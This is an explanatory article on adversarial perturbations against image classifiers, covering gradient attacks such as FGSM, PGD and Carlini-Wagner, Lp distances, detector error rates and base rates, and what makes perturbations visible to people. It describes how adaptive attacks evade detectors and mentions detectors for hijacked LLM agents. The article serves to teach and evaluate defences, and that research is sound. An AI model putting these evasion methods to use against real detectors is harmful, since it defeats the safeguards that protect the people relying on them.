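# How detectable adversarial perturbations are, and whether detectors can rely on the features they measure

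## What an adversarial perturbation is and how detection is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change made to an input so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example when a person would still see the original class, as when a classifier labels a photograph "truck" but a person still sees a dog. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terminology from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) class this as an evasion attack because the attacker changes the inputs to a finished model, not its training. They describe evasion attacks on spam filters in 2004. The modern work dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's groups independently found a general method for producing adversarial examples.

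Early on, researchers tried to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, but these defences failed. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), researchers then turned to building detectors, which accept an input or reject it as adversarial.

### How an attacker finds a perturbation

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class scores. The image x is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. The network turns this list into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, Z(x), and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

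Fᵢ(x) = exp(Zᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's label is the class with the highest probability.

Training such a network means computing how a loss (a number that is high when the output is wrong) responds to each of the network's weights, and then nudging the weights to lower it. The same calculation also gives the gradient with respect to the input, that is, how the loss responds to each pixel value. An attacker holds the weights fixed and nudges the pixels to raise the loss. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, write as

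η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where η is the perturbation, J the training loss, θ the weights, y the correct label and ε a cap on the change to any one value. Every value moves up or down by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose score is the weighted sum w·x, to explain why such small steps are enough. Adding a perturbation η to the input changes the score by w·η. If the attacker sets η to ε times the sign of each weight, every term in that sum is positive, and the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. So the effect grows with the number of inputs while the largest single change stays at ε. A common setting is ε = 8/255, about 3% of the full intensity range. At that setting, the score moves by about 96 times m on a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, and by about 4,700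 times m on a 224×224 colour image. Random noise of the same size has no comparable effect, because its positive and negative contributions cancel and its expected effect on the score is zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the recipe to work. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, a single step with ε = 0.1 raised one network's error rate to 87%, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Checking for low classifier confidence would therefore have been of little use in detecting these perturbations.

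The fast gradient sign method is deliberately crude and perturbs the image in a single step. Stronger attacks take many small steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) brings the image back within the permitted range after each step, and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

The formula above describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label t in advance and lowers the loss for t. In their review of detectors, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues note that targeted attacks need larger perturbations and succeed less often, because fewer changes lead to the one class the attacker wants. A reported perturbation size is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the attack was targeted.

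### Distances and datasets

Size itself needs a definition. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three distances in common use. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. They can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders, as a 28×28 grey image shows:

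| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Every pixel shifts by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

By L0 and L2 the single white dot is the smaller change, and by L-infinity the overall shift is. (Many papers give L-infinity limits in steps of an 8-bit image, so "ε = 8" means 8/255.)

None of the three distances measures what people notice. Carlini and Wagner say this too, and *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) supports it with a behavioural study in which no distance in this family fitted human perception. The same paper surveyed 32 publications and found that 27 used such distances in attacks, about half of them because other papers had.

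Most of the evidence on detection comes from three collections of images. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet holds larger images, which classifiers usually sort into 1,000 classes.

### Three meanings of "detectable"

Papers use the word "detectable" for at least three different properties.

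In one sense, a perturbation is detectable if a person can see it. Researchers can test this by showing people images and asking them whether they see a change. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks models that take both images and text, reports such a test. Participants saw 25 perturbed and 25 clean images and knew that they were looking for perturbations. They flagged 42% of the perturbed images at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8.

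Another is separability. A researcher runs a known attack on a set of images and computes a number, called the detection statistic, from each image or from the network's response to it. Separability means that this number tends to differ between attacked and clean images.

The last is robust detection, in which the statistic still separates attacks from clean inputs when the attacker knows about the detector and tries to evade it.

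A statistic can easily separate adversarial images from clean ones even when the perturbation is not visible. In natural MNIST images, the border pixels are almost always exactly 0, while typical attacks leave faint positive values there. Carlini and Wagner traced one detector's success on MNIST to this difference, which depends on how the dataset was assembled. On CIFAR-10, the same statistic showed no difference between attacks and clean images. In other cases, a statistic may pick up traces of one attack program, or real but fragile patterns in the data that later work calls non-robust features.

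A perturbation can also be obvious to a person and still escape a detector. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reversed the usual attack by changing images so much that a person would no longer recognise them, while the model kept its original, correct label. These are not adversarial examples in the ordinary sense. Detectors based on the model's confidence flagged none of them. A detector based on how far the network's internal activations lay from their normal range flagged all of them, but Borji could evade that one too.

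Adversarial inputs can be separable from normal ones without being robustly detectable, because an attacker who knows about the detector can add its detection statistic to the function that the attack minimises. Without that knowledge, the attacker optimises against the classifier alone, and any change in the statistic is a by-product. Carlini and Wagner tested a detector that runs the network many times with random parts switched off (a technique called dropout) and flags inputs on which the predictions vary. Against attacks that ignored it, it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. When they rebuilt the attack to evade the detector, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the new perturbations were about five times larger but still invisible. On MNIST the average L2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people begin to notice. So a detector that attackers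 can evade may still push them towards visible perturbations.

### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner sort attackers by their knowledge of the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's trained parameters and can optimise against it directly. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute detector, attacks it, and relies on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to work on another.

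A detector that fails against the zero-knowledge attacker has failed outright. Passing that test shows separability and no more.

An attacker's knowledge of the classifier is separate from its knowledge of the detector, and the term "white-box" is used inconsistently. Aldahdooh and colleagues call an attacker "white-box" if it knows everything about the classifier and "black-box" if it can only submit inputs and read outputs. Under this definition, researchers can truthfully report that their detector catches white-box attacks even if the attacker did not know there was a detector. Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" more broadly to include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

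Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, recommend testing against attackers with perfect knowledge where possible, even though real attackers will often know less. Their reason is an old principle from cryptography that a system should not depend on its design staying secret. Past results support the recommendation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attackers in the original publication and then failed against stronger ones.

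### Error rates

A detector computes a statistic for each input and flags the input if the statistic is beyond a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing has an AUC of 50%. An AUC near zero means adversarial inputs look less suspicious than clean ones.

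Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) report such reversals in *Learning to Verify*. They tested four established kinds of detector on CIFAR-10 with attacks that targeted the detectors' scores, and the AUCs fell to between 0.6% and 3%. Their own detector, a second network trained on adaptive attacks to check the classifier's predictions, kept an AUC of 79%.

That is a large improvement, but the AUC overstates how useful the detector would be in practice, because it averages over the whole curve, including false positive rates too high to be acceptable. With the threshold set so that 5% of clean images trigger an alarm, the new detector caught 39% of the attacks, and at 1% it caught 21.5%. Against an attack limited by L2 distance, the AUC was still 65%, but the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate was 1.4%. Carlini and Wagner had already recommended in 2017 that papers report the true positive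 rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the ROC curve as well.

### When attacks are rare

Even 1% may be far too many. Suppose that a detector has a 95% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate, and that one input in 10,000 is an attack. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 clean images. The detector catches 95 of the attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms. Of its 10,094 alarms, 0.94% are real. In general, if p is the share of inputs that are attacks, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate,

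share of alarms that are real = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p))

This share is the detector's precision. Catching every attack would barely raise it, because only 100 of the 10,099 alarms would be real, which is still under 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one clean input in 10,500, roughly a hundredth of its original value.

The ROC curve doesn't show this problem, because neither of its axes depends on how common attacks are. Arp and colleagues give the example of a detector with a 99% true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, which looks excellent on the curve. With one attack per 100 clean inputs, this detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. They recommend reporting precision alongside the true positive rate.

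Stefan Axelsson made this argument for network intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) estimates how many analysts would be needed to check the alerts. If 0.37% of packets raise a false alarm, traffic is 2.5 terabytes a day, and each analyst can check 12 alerts an hour, every shift needs about 37,000 analysts. Erbacher also found that papers define "false alarm rate" in conflicting ways. In some, it is the share of clean inputs that raise an alarm, and in others, it is the share of alarms that are false. In the example above, the first figure is 1% and the second is 99%.

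The arithmetic applies to any detector of rare attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors meant to flag AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One had an AUC of 0.879, yet when 2% of the runs were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for each true one. Its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. A false positive rate measured on a clean test set may therefore underestimate the rate in a system whose everyday inputs are stranger than the test set.

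## How the attack's loss function sets the size and confidence of a perturbation

A detector's error rates depend on the attack used to test it, and attacks differ in what they optimise. Some search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Others set a maximum size in advance and search within that limit for the change that most increases the network's loss. The two kinds of attack produce different perturbations, even on the same image and network.

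### A classifier with two pixels

A linear classifier with two pixels is enough to show most of the differences. Suppose that the correct class leads the wrong one by a margin of 2. The attacker moves the first pixel by a and the second by b, each in the direction that lowers the margin, and the margin falls by 3a + 4b. The weights are therefore (3, 4). The label flips when the margin reaches 0, so the attacker needs 3a + 4b = 2. (Assume that both pixels have room to move.)

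The smallest change that gets there depends on how distance is measured. Under L2, it points in the direction of the weights and is (0.24, 0.32), with length 0.4. Under L-infinity, both pixels move equally, by 2/7 or about 0.29. If only one pixel may change, the second should move by 0.5, because the first would have to move by 0.67. Each size is the margin divided by a measure of the weights: their Euclidean length (5), their sum (7) or the largest of them (4).

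If the attacker wants the wrong class to lead by 3, the margin has to fall by 5 instead of 2, and the smallest L2 change grows from 0.4 to 1.0. Another attacker sets an L-infinity limit of 0.5 and lowers the margin as far as that allows. Both pixels move by the full 0.5, and the margin ends at -1.5, although moving each pixel by 0.29 would have flipped the label.

| Attacker's aim | Change | L2 | L-infinity | Final margin |
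|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L2 change | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Smallest L-infinity change | (0.29, 0.29) | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0 |
| One pixel only | (0, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Smallest L2 change with a lead of 3 | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.00 | 0.80 | -3 |
| Most damage within L-infinity 0.5 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 | 0.50 | -1.5 |

The attack in the last row makes an L2 change of 0.71, close to the minimum of 0.70 needed to reach a margin of -1.5. Its perturbation is large because the wrong class leads by more than is needed to change the label. A minimum-distortion attacker fixes this lead, so the perturbation size varies from image to image. The lead varies instead when the attacker has a fixed perturbation budget.

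### The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack

Deep networks are not linear, so the attacker has to search for the smallest change. Carlini and Wagner state the problem as finding the smallest δ for which the network gives x + δ the target label t and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Gradient methods cannot use the condition on the label directly, because a label flips all at once and provides no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a loss f that falls smoothly as the target class catches up, and they minimise

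‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term is the squared L2 distortion. In f, the inner maximum is the highest logit among all classes other than t, and the target's logit is subtracted from it. The difference is positive when another class has a higher logit than the target, and negative when the target's logit is highest. The outer maximum keeps f from falling below −κ. Once the target's logit exceeds the others by κ, only the distortion is left to reduce, so the search ends with a lead of about κ. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 in their main experiments, which puts the adversarial example right at the decision boundary.

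Under softmax, the ratio of two class probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so a lead of κ makes the target e^κ times as probable as its closest rival. At a lead of 0 the two are equally probable. At a lead of 5 the target is 148 times as probable, and at 20 about 485 million times. The typical size of the logits varies between networks, though, so the same κ can be much harder to reach on one network than on another.

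The constant c sets how much distortion the search allows for a given reduction in f. For the two-pixel classifier, if c is below 0.16, the distortion term outweighs the loss and the search stops while the label is still correct. If c is 0.16 or higher, the search ends at (0.24, 0.32). Reaching the full lead of 3 requires a c of at least 0.4.

Too large a c does no harm in the linear case, but it does on a real network, because the first steps follow whichever direction lowers f fastest, almost regardless of distance, and the search may never get back to the smaller perturbation. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations. They therefore look for the smallest c that works. In their comparison of losses, this took 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser.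 In 70% of cases, the smallest working c gave a distortion within 5% of the best achievable with any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

There remains the condition that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner meet it by searching over a new variable w, one per pixel value, and setting

x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every w gives a valid pixel. A w of 0 is mid-grey, and a w of 2 is 98% of the way from black to white. Clipping the pixels after each step also keeps them valid, but it interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. With the logit loss and random target classes on MNIST, the choice mattered little, as the average L2 distortion was 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 with clipping.

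Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. These perturbations are small enough that rounding can undo them. When it did, Carlini and Wagner searched for a working attack by changing one pixel value at a time, and the search always succeeded.

### Why logits work where probabilities fail

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses, including the logit loss. On MNIST with random targets, the attack succeeded on every image with the logit loss, but on only 44% when they computed the same difference from probabilities instead of logits. With a loss that pushed the target's probability above 0.5, it succeeded on 55%. The probability version of the logit loss had a slightly lower average distortion than the original, 3.22 against 3.47, but the averages cover only successful attacks, which were probably on the easier images. Cross-entropy, the usual choice in earlier work, succeeded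 every time with an average distortion of 4.35, about a quarter more than the logit loss.

The reason is the shape of softmax. Along a straight line from the original image to the adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, but softmax turns this into an S-shaped rise in probability, nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary. With two classes and the target's logit 10 below the other, the target's probability rises at a rate of 0.000045 per unit of logit difference. When the logits are equal, the rate is 0.25, about 5,500 times higher.

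No single value of c works at both ends of such a curve. If c is large enough to move the search away from the original image, the distortion term is negligible by the time the search nears the boundary. For one of the poorly performing losses, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a roughly 500,000-fold increase. When the loss is computed from logits, its slope stays roughly constant, so one value of c works throughout the search.

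Defensive distillation makes the flat part completely flat. The defence trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T (the "temperature") before softmax, then trains a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, on the first network's output probabilities. In use, the second network runs without the division. Because training fitted the logits after division by T, the raw logits are roughly T times too large. At T = 100, the sum of their absolute values averaged 482, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. Softmax then returns probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero, so attacks that rely on probabilities have no gradient to follow. The defence's original evaluation had reported that it cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%.

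In an earlier short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) restored a standard attack by shrinking the softmax inputs back down and making two other minor changes. It then succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Distillation had hidden the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. The logit-based attacks need no such changes, and Carlini and Wagner report success on every image. For random targets, distillation raised the average L2 distortion from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, which they call marginal protection. The CIFAR-10 distortion almost doubled, but 0.60 spread evenly over the image is still less than three 8-bit steps per value. On MNIST, they varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found no relation to the distortion the attack needed (a correlation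 of −0.05).

Dividing the logits by T should also have made the fast gradient sign method work again, but it didn't, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### The L0 and L-infinity versions

A count of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack works by elimination. It runs the L2 attack, estimates how much each pixel's change contributed to lowering f, and freezes the least useful pixel at its original value. It repeats these steps on the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails. On the two-pixel classifier, the L2 solution lowers f by 0.72 through the first pixel and 1.28 through the second, so the L0 attack would freeze the first pixel and arrive at the perturbation (0, 0.5). On a real network, the final set of changed pixels may not be the smallest possible.

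L-infinity has a different problem because, if the attacker penalises only the largest change, each step shrinks that change while the second-largest can grow, and the search alternates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change that exceeds a threshold τ. They start τ at 1, lower it by 10% each time all changes fit below it, and stop when at least one does not.

Their comparison with earlier attacks used 1,000 images from each dataset. The figures below are average distortions over successful attacks only, with target classes chosen at random. The saliency map attack is an earlier L0 method that selects pixels to change two at a time. Iterative gradient sign repeats the fast gradient sign step in small increments.

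| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini-Wagner | 16 | 13 |
| L0 | Saliency map, using logits | 56 | 58 |
| L-infinity | Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 |
| L-infinity | Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 |
| L-infinity | Fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42% success) | 0.029 (51% success) |

The main competing L2 attack was DeepFool, which is untargeted. It treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest boundary as in the two-pixel calculation, and repeats. When the Carlini-Wagner attack used the easiest target class for each image, its average L2 change was 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool.

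The advantage was much smaller under L-infinity. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign found slightly smaller changes (0.0078 compared with 0.0092). On ImageNet, untargeted L-infinity perturbations averaged 0.004, about one step of an 8-bit image.

### Attacks that spend a fixed budget

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off for the attacker between reducing the loss and reducing the size of the perturbation. A minimum-distortion attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. A fixed-budget attack optimises the loss while keeping the perturbation within a set size limit.

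Projected gradient descent is the standard fixed-budget attack, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made this kind of search part of training, so that the network learns from the perturbed images. Under an L-infinity limit, each step is

x ← P( x + step size × sign(∇ₓ loss) )

where P returns any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the edge of the permitted range, and keeps all pixels between 0 and 1. The objective contains no reward for a smaller perturbation. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, and it goes on rising after the label has flipped. The perturbation therefore tends to grow until it reaches the limit.

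Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method as the best L-infinity step for a linear approximation of the loss. The method changes every input value by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in one step, so ε almost entirely determines the size of the perturbation. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), a larger ε makes misclassification more likely and the change easier for a person to notice.

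A small L-infinity limit can still allow a large L2 distortion. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) gives an L2 size of about 5 when every value in a 224×224 colour image moves by 3/255. For a CIFAR-10 image at the common limit of 8/255, the same calculation gives 1.74, more than five times the 0.33 that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed on average to reach a random target class on an undefended network.

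### Choosing a loss within a budget

The loss and the size constraint are separate choices, so an attacker can run projected gradient descent on the Carlini-Wagner logit difference. In an untargeted attack, this raises the highest wrong logit relative to the correct one. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) uses this method because it produces stronger attacks than cross-entropy does.

Cross-entropy has two weaknesses here. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write its gradient as

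∇ₓ CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ

where y is the correct class, z the logits and p the probabilities. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, then 1 − p_y and all the other probabilities are close to 0, and the whole gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence on which this happened at almost every pixel value, so that projected gradient descent achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant changes none of the network's labels, but it made the attack work.

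The other weakness of cross-entropy appears with three or more classes. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1 and the attacker can bring the two wrong classes either to 0.9 and 0.9 or to 1.1 and −3. The first option gives the higher cross-entropy, 1.03 against 0.75, but only the second changes the label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a full example of this kind, in which the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy fails and the one that maximises the logit difference succeeds within the same budget. The logit difference avoids the problem because it is negative for every correct label and zero or above for every error, as *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) sets out.

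The choice of loss matters more for some networks than for others. Croce and Hein attacked 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity perturbations. With the best version of ordinary projected gradient descent, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy and 50.42% under the Carlini-Wagner loss, so cross-entropy made the networks look about four points more robust. For networks trained against L2 perturbations, the two losses gave only marginally different results.

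The gap can be much wider in attacks that only submit inputs and read the scores. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tested one of these, the Square Attack, on ResNet-50, an ImageNet-type network. The attack succeeded 98.7% of the time with the logit difference and 85.0% with cross-entropy. Committing early to one wrong class raised the success rate with cross-entropy to 98.0%, which suggests that the attack had been losing time by not concentrating on a single class.

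Croce and Hein also proposed their own loss, the difference of logits ratio. It divides the logit difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect. They combined versions of projected gradient descent on this loss and on cross-entropy with two other attacks, the Square Attack and the minimum-distortion attack FAB. The combination, AutoAttack, became the usual test of robustness. They ran it on more than 50 published networks. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but two of the networks, and more than ten points lower for 13.

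Within a budget, a better loss mainly makes the attack succeed on more images. It has little effect on the size of each perturbation, because neither loss favours stopping early.

### Recent minimum-distortion attacks

The Carlini-Wagner attacks no longer find the smallest perturbations. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. They scored each implementation by how close it came to the smallest perturbation found by any of the attacks, with 100% meaning it matched. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the best L2 attacks scored 98.9% and the best implementation of Carlini-Wagner scored 96%. Another implementation of the same attack scored 65.3%, so a paper that reports using "the C&W attack" may have used a much weaker version. The L-infinity version was among the five worst attacks on CIFAR-10,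 with an average of 62.5%. The limit of 2,000 passes puts Carlini-Wagner at a disadvantage because it was designed for repeated runs of 10,000 steps, so its scores reflect how much computation it needs as well as how small its perturbations can eventually get.

Newer methods often don't use c. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, turn projected gradient descent into a minimum-distortion attack by adjusting its limit as it runs. The limit shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation so far when the attack succeeds and grows when it fails. They calculate the starting limit as in the two-pixel example, using the network's gradient. Their pool of seven attacks does not include Carlini-Wagner. They tested their L2 combination of attacks on 13 defended networks that they had not used to choose it. On 12 of them, with 4,000 passes per image, it came at least as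 close as AutoAttack to the smallest known perturbations.

A minimum-distortion attack also gives a distance for each image, so a researcher can calculate robust accuracy at every ε instead of just one. Scionis and colleagues found that the ranking of defences depends heavily on ε. Under L2, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places when ε changed. A detection rate measured at one ε could change just as much at another.

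### What the choice does to a perturbation's visible and statistical traces

The distance metric in the attack's objective determines how the perturbation is spread across the image. An L2 attack changes many pixels slightly, with the largest changes where the network is most sensitive. An L-infinity attack pushes the changes towards a uniform size, and an L0 attack concentrates them in a few pixels. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that their L0 changes were noticeable and that almost all of their L2 adversarial images were indistinguishable from the original digits.

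Attacks limited by L1 distance, the sum of all absolute changes, typically put large changes on few values. This concentration is partly a result of how the attacks search and is not always necessary for success. In the two-pixel example, the smallest successful L1 change is 0.5 on one pixel, but changing both by 0.29 raises the total by only 14%. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) kept the L1 budget and added a cap on the change to any single value. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, caps of at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of the original success rate. The largest change fell by a median of 80%, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled.

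The attack had to search under the cap from the start, because trimming a finished perturbation to fit lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points. The tightest cap under which attacks still worked varied more among adversarially trained networks. Still, a detector that looks for isolated large changes could miss an attack that has the same total budget but makes no such changes.

A small lead over the correct class can also reveal an attack. At κ = 0, the network is nearly undecided between two classes, which is unusual for a clean image, and a slight further disturbance may restore the correct label. An attacker can remove these signs by raising κ, but this makes the perturbation larger. In the two-pixel example, each extra unit of lead adds 0.2 to the L2 distance. A fixed-budget attack often has a large lead already, because it continues past the boundary. A detector that looks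 for indecision may therefore catch the smaller perturbation and miss the larger one.

The same lead helps a perturbation transfer to another classifier. Suppose a second two-pixel classifier has weights (4, 3) and also starts with a margin of 2. The smallest L2 change for the first classifier, (0.24, 0.32), lowers the second one's margin by 1.92, which is not quite enough to flip its label. The version with a lead of 3 lowers the margin by 4.8, and the fixed-budget change of (0.5, 0.5) lowers it by 3.5, so both flip the label.

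Carlini and Wagner measured how often adversarial examples transferred between two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. The transfer rate rose steadily with the confidence parameter κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20. Transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one needed κ = 40. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeated the distillation test and reached a transfer rate of nearly 98% for random targets at κ = 50. Above κ = 50, adversarial examples became hard to produce even for the network under direct attack.

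*TREND* (2020) also found that perturbations from projected gradient descent transferred more readily than those from DeepFool or from Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0, and that raising κ improved transfer but increased distortion. In image forensics, where classifiers look for signs of manipulation, ordinary adversarial examples often fail to transfer. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) improved their transfer by requiring a larger logit gap, which slightly increased distortion. The smallest perturbations are therefore useful mostly to attackers who can compute gradients on the actual network. Attackers who have to use a substitute network usually need larger perturbations, which give a detector more to measure.

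## What makes a perturbation visible to people

Take a photograph of a cat and move 288 of its red values 50 steps towards mid-grey on the 8-bit scale. The L2 distortion is 3.3, wherever in the picture those values lie. Yet most people would probably notice the change around the cat's eyes and miss it at 288 random positions, judging by the behavioural study in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*

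Participants started from the original photograph and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation one step at a time, stopping when they first saw a difference. They could step back to the original to check. The researchers used three photographs (a panda, a macaw and a cat) and ten kinds of perturbation, and analysed results from the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check. On the cat, the median participant noticed a change around the eyes at 37 steps and a scattered change at 62. At any given step, the two changes are the same size under every Lp distance, including L0, L2 and L-infinity, so no Lp distance can account for this gap.

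In the panda picture, participants noticed a change to a 101×101 square in the centre at a median of 6 steps. When the same change covered the whole picture, the median was 9.5 steps. At equal strength, the square is not the larger change under any Lp distance, because the whole-picture change includes it. The researchers suspect that the square's edges stood out against the black-and-white fur.

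### What people notice

Texture makes changes harder to see. A pixel that differs from its neighbours by a few steps stands out in a patch of clear sky, where neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, but not in fur or gravel, where they already differ by more than that. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, note that changes along horizontal and vertical edges are also easy to spot.

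The visibility of a perturbation also depends on which colour channel it changes. In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) filled a small patch with bright green and added the same random noise, up to 15 steps per pixel, to either the green channel or the blue one. The two perturbations have identical Lp sizes, but only the noise in the green channel is visible. People get most of their sense of brightness from green light and little from blue, so the standard brightness formula for screens gives green a weight of 0.72 and blue 0.07. People also see fine detail better in brightness than in colour, which is why JPEG compression usually stores colour at a lower resolution.

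Visibility also depends on spatial frequency, which is how quickly a pattern alternates across the image. Human vision is most sensitive to patterns of medium fineness. A very fine pattern blurs into its average, and a very gradual one can pass for a change in lighting. In the macaw image, participants noticed a projected gradient descent perturbation at a median L2 distortion of 4.1, compared with 17.3 for moving every value towards mid-grey by the same amount, which mostly lowers the contrast. How fine a pattern looks depends on the screen and the viewing distance, so the same file can look clean on a phone and noisy on a large monitor.

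Visibility also depends on whether a perturbation makes a few strong changes or many weak ones. On the cat, participants noticed a change to an 8×12 rectangle at a median of 35 steps and a change to a 101×101 square at 12. They tolerated a larger L-infinity distance in the small rectangle (0.14 against 0.05) but a much smaller L2 distance (2.3 against 8.2). A limit on either distance therefore allows some perturbations that people see and rules out others that they would miss.

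Lp distances are worst at measuring visibility when the whole image moves. A slight rotation or shift is almost impossible to notice, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out, but it can produce a very large Lp distance because it changes nearly every pixel.

### Colour distance

An attacker who knows all this can build it into the objective. Zhao and colleagues kept the Carlini-Wagner loss but replaced the L2 term with CIEDE2000, a formula that the International Commission on Illumination fitted to human colour judgements. For one pixel, with the usual settings, it is

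ΔE = √( (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + ΔR )

where ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in lightness, colourfulness and hue. The S terms rescale these differences to match human sensitivity, and ΔR corrects for an interaction between colourfulness and hue. The attack then minimises

‖ΔE(x, x′)‖₂ + c · f(x′)

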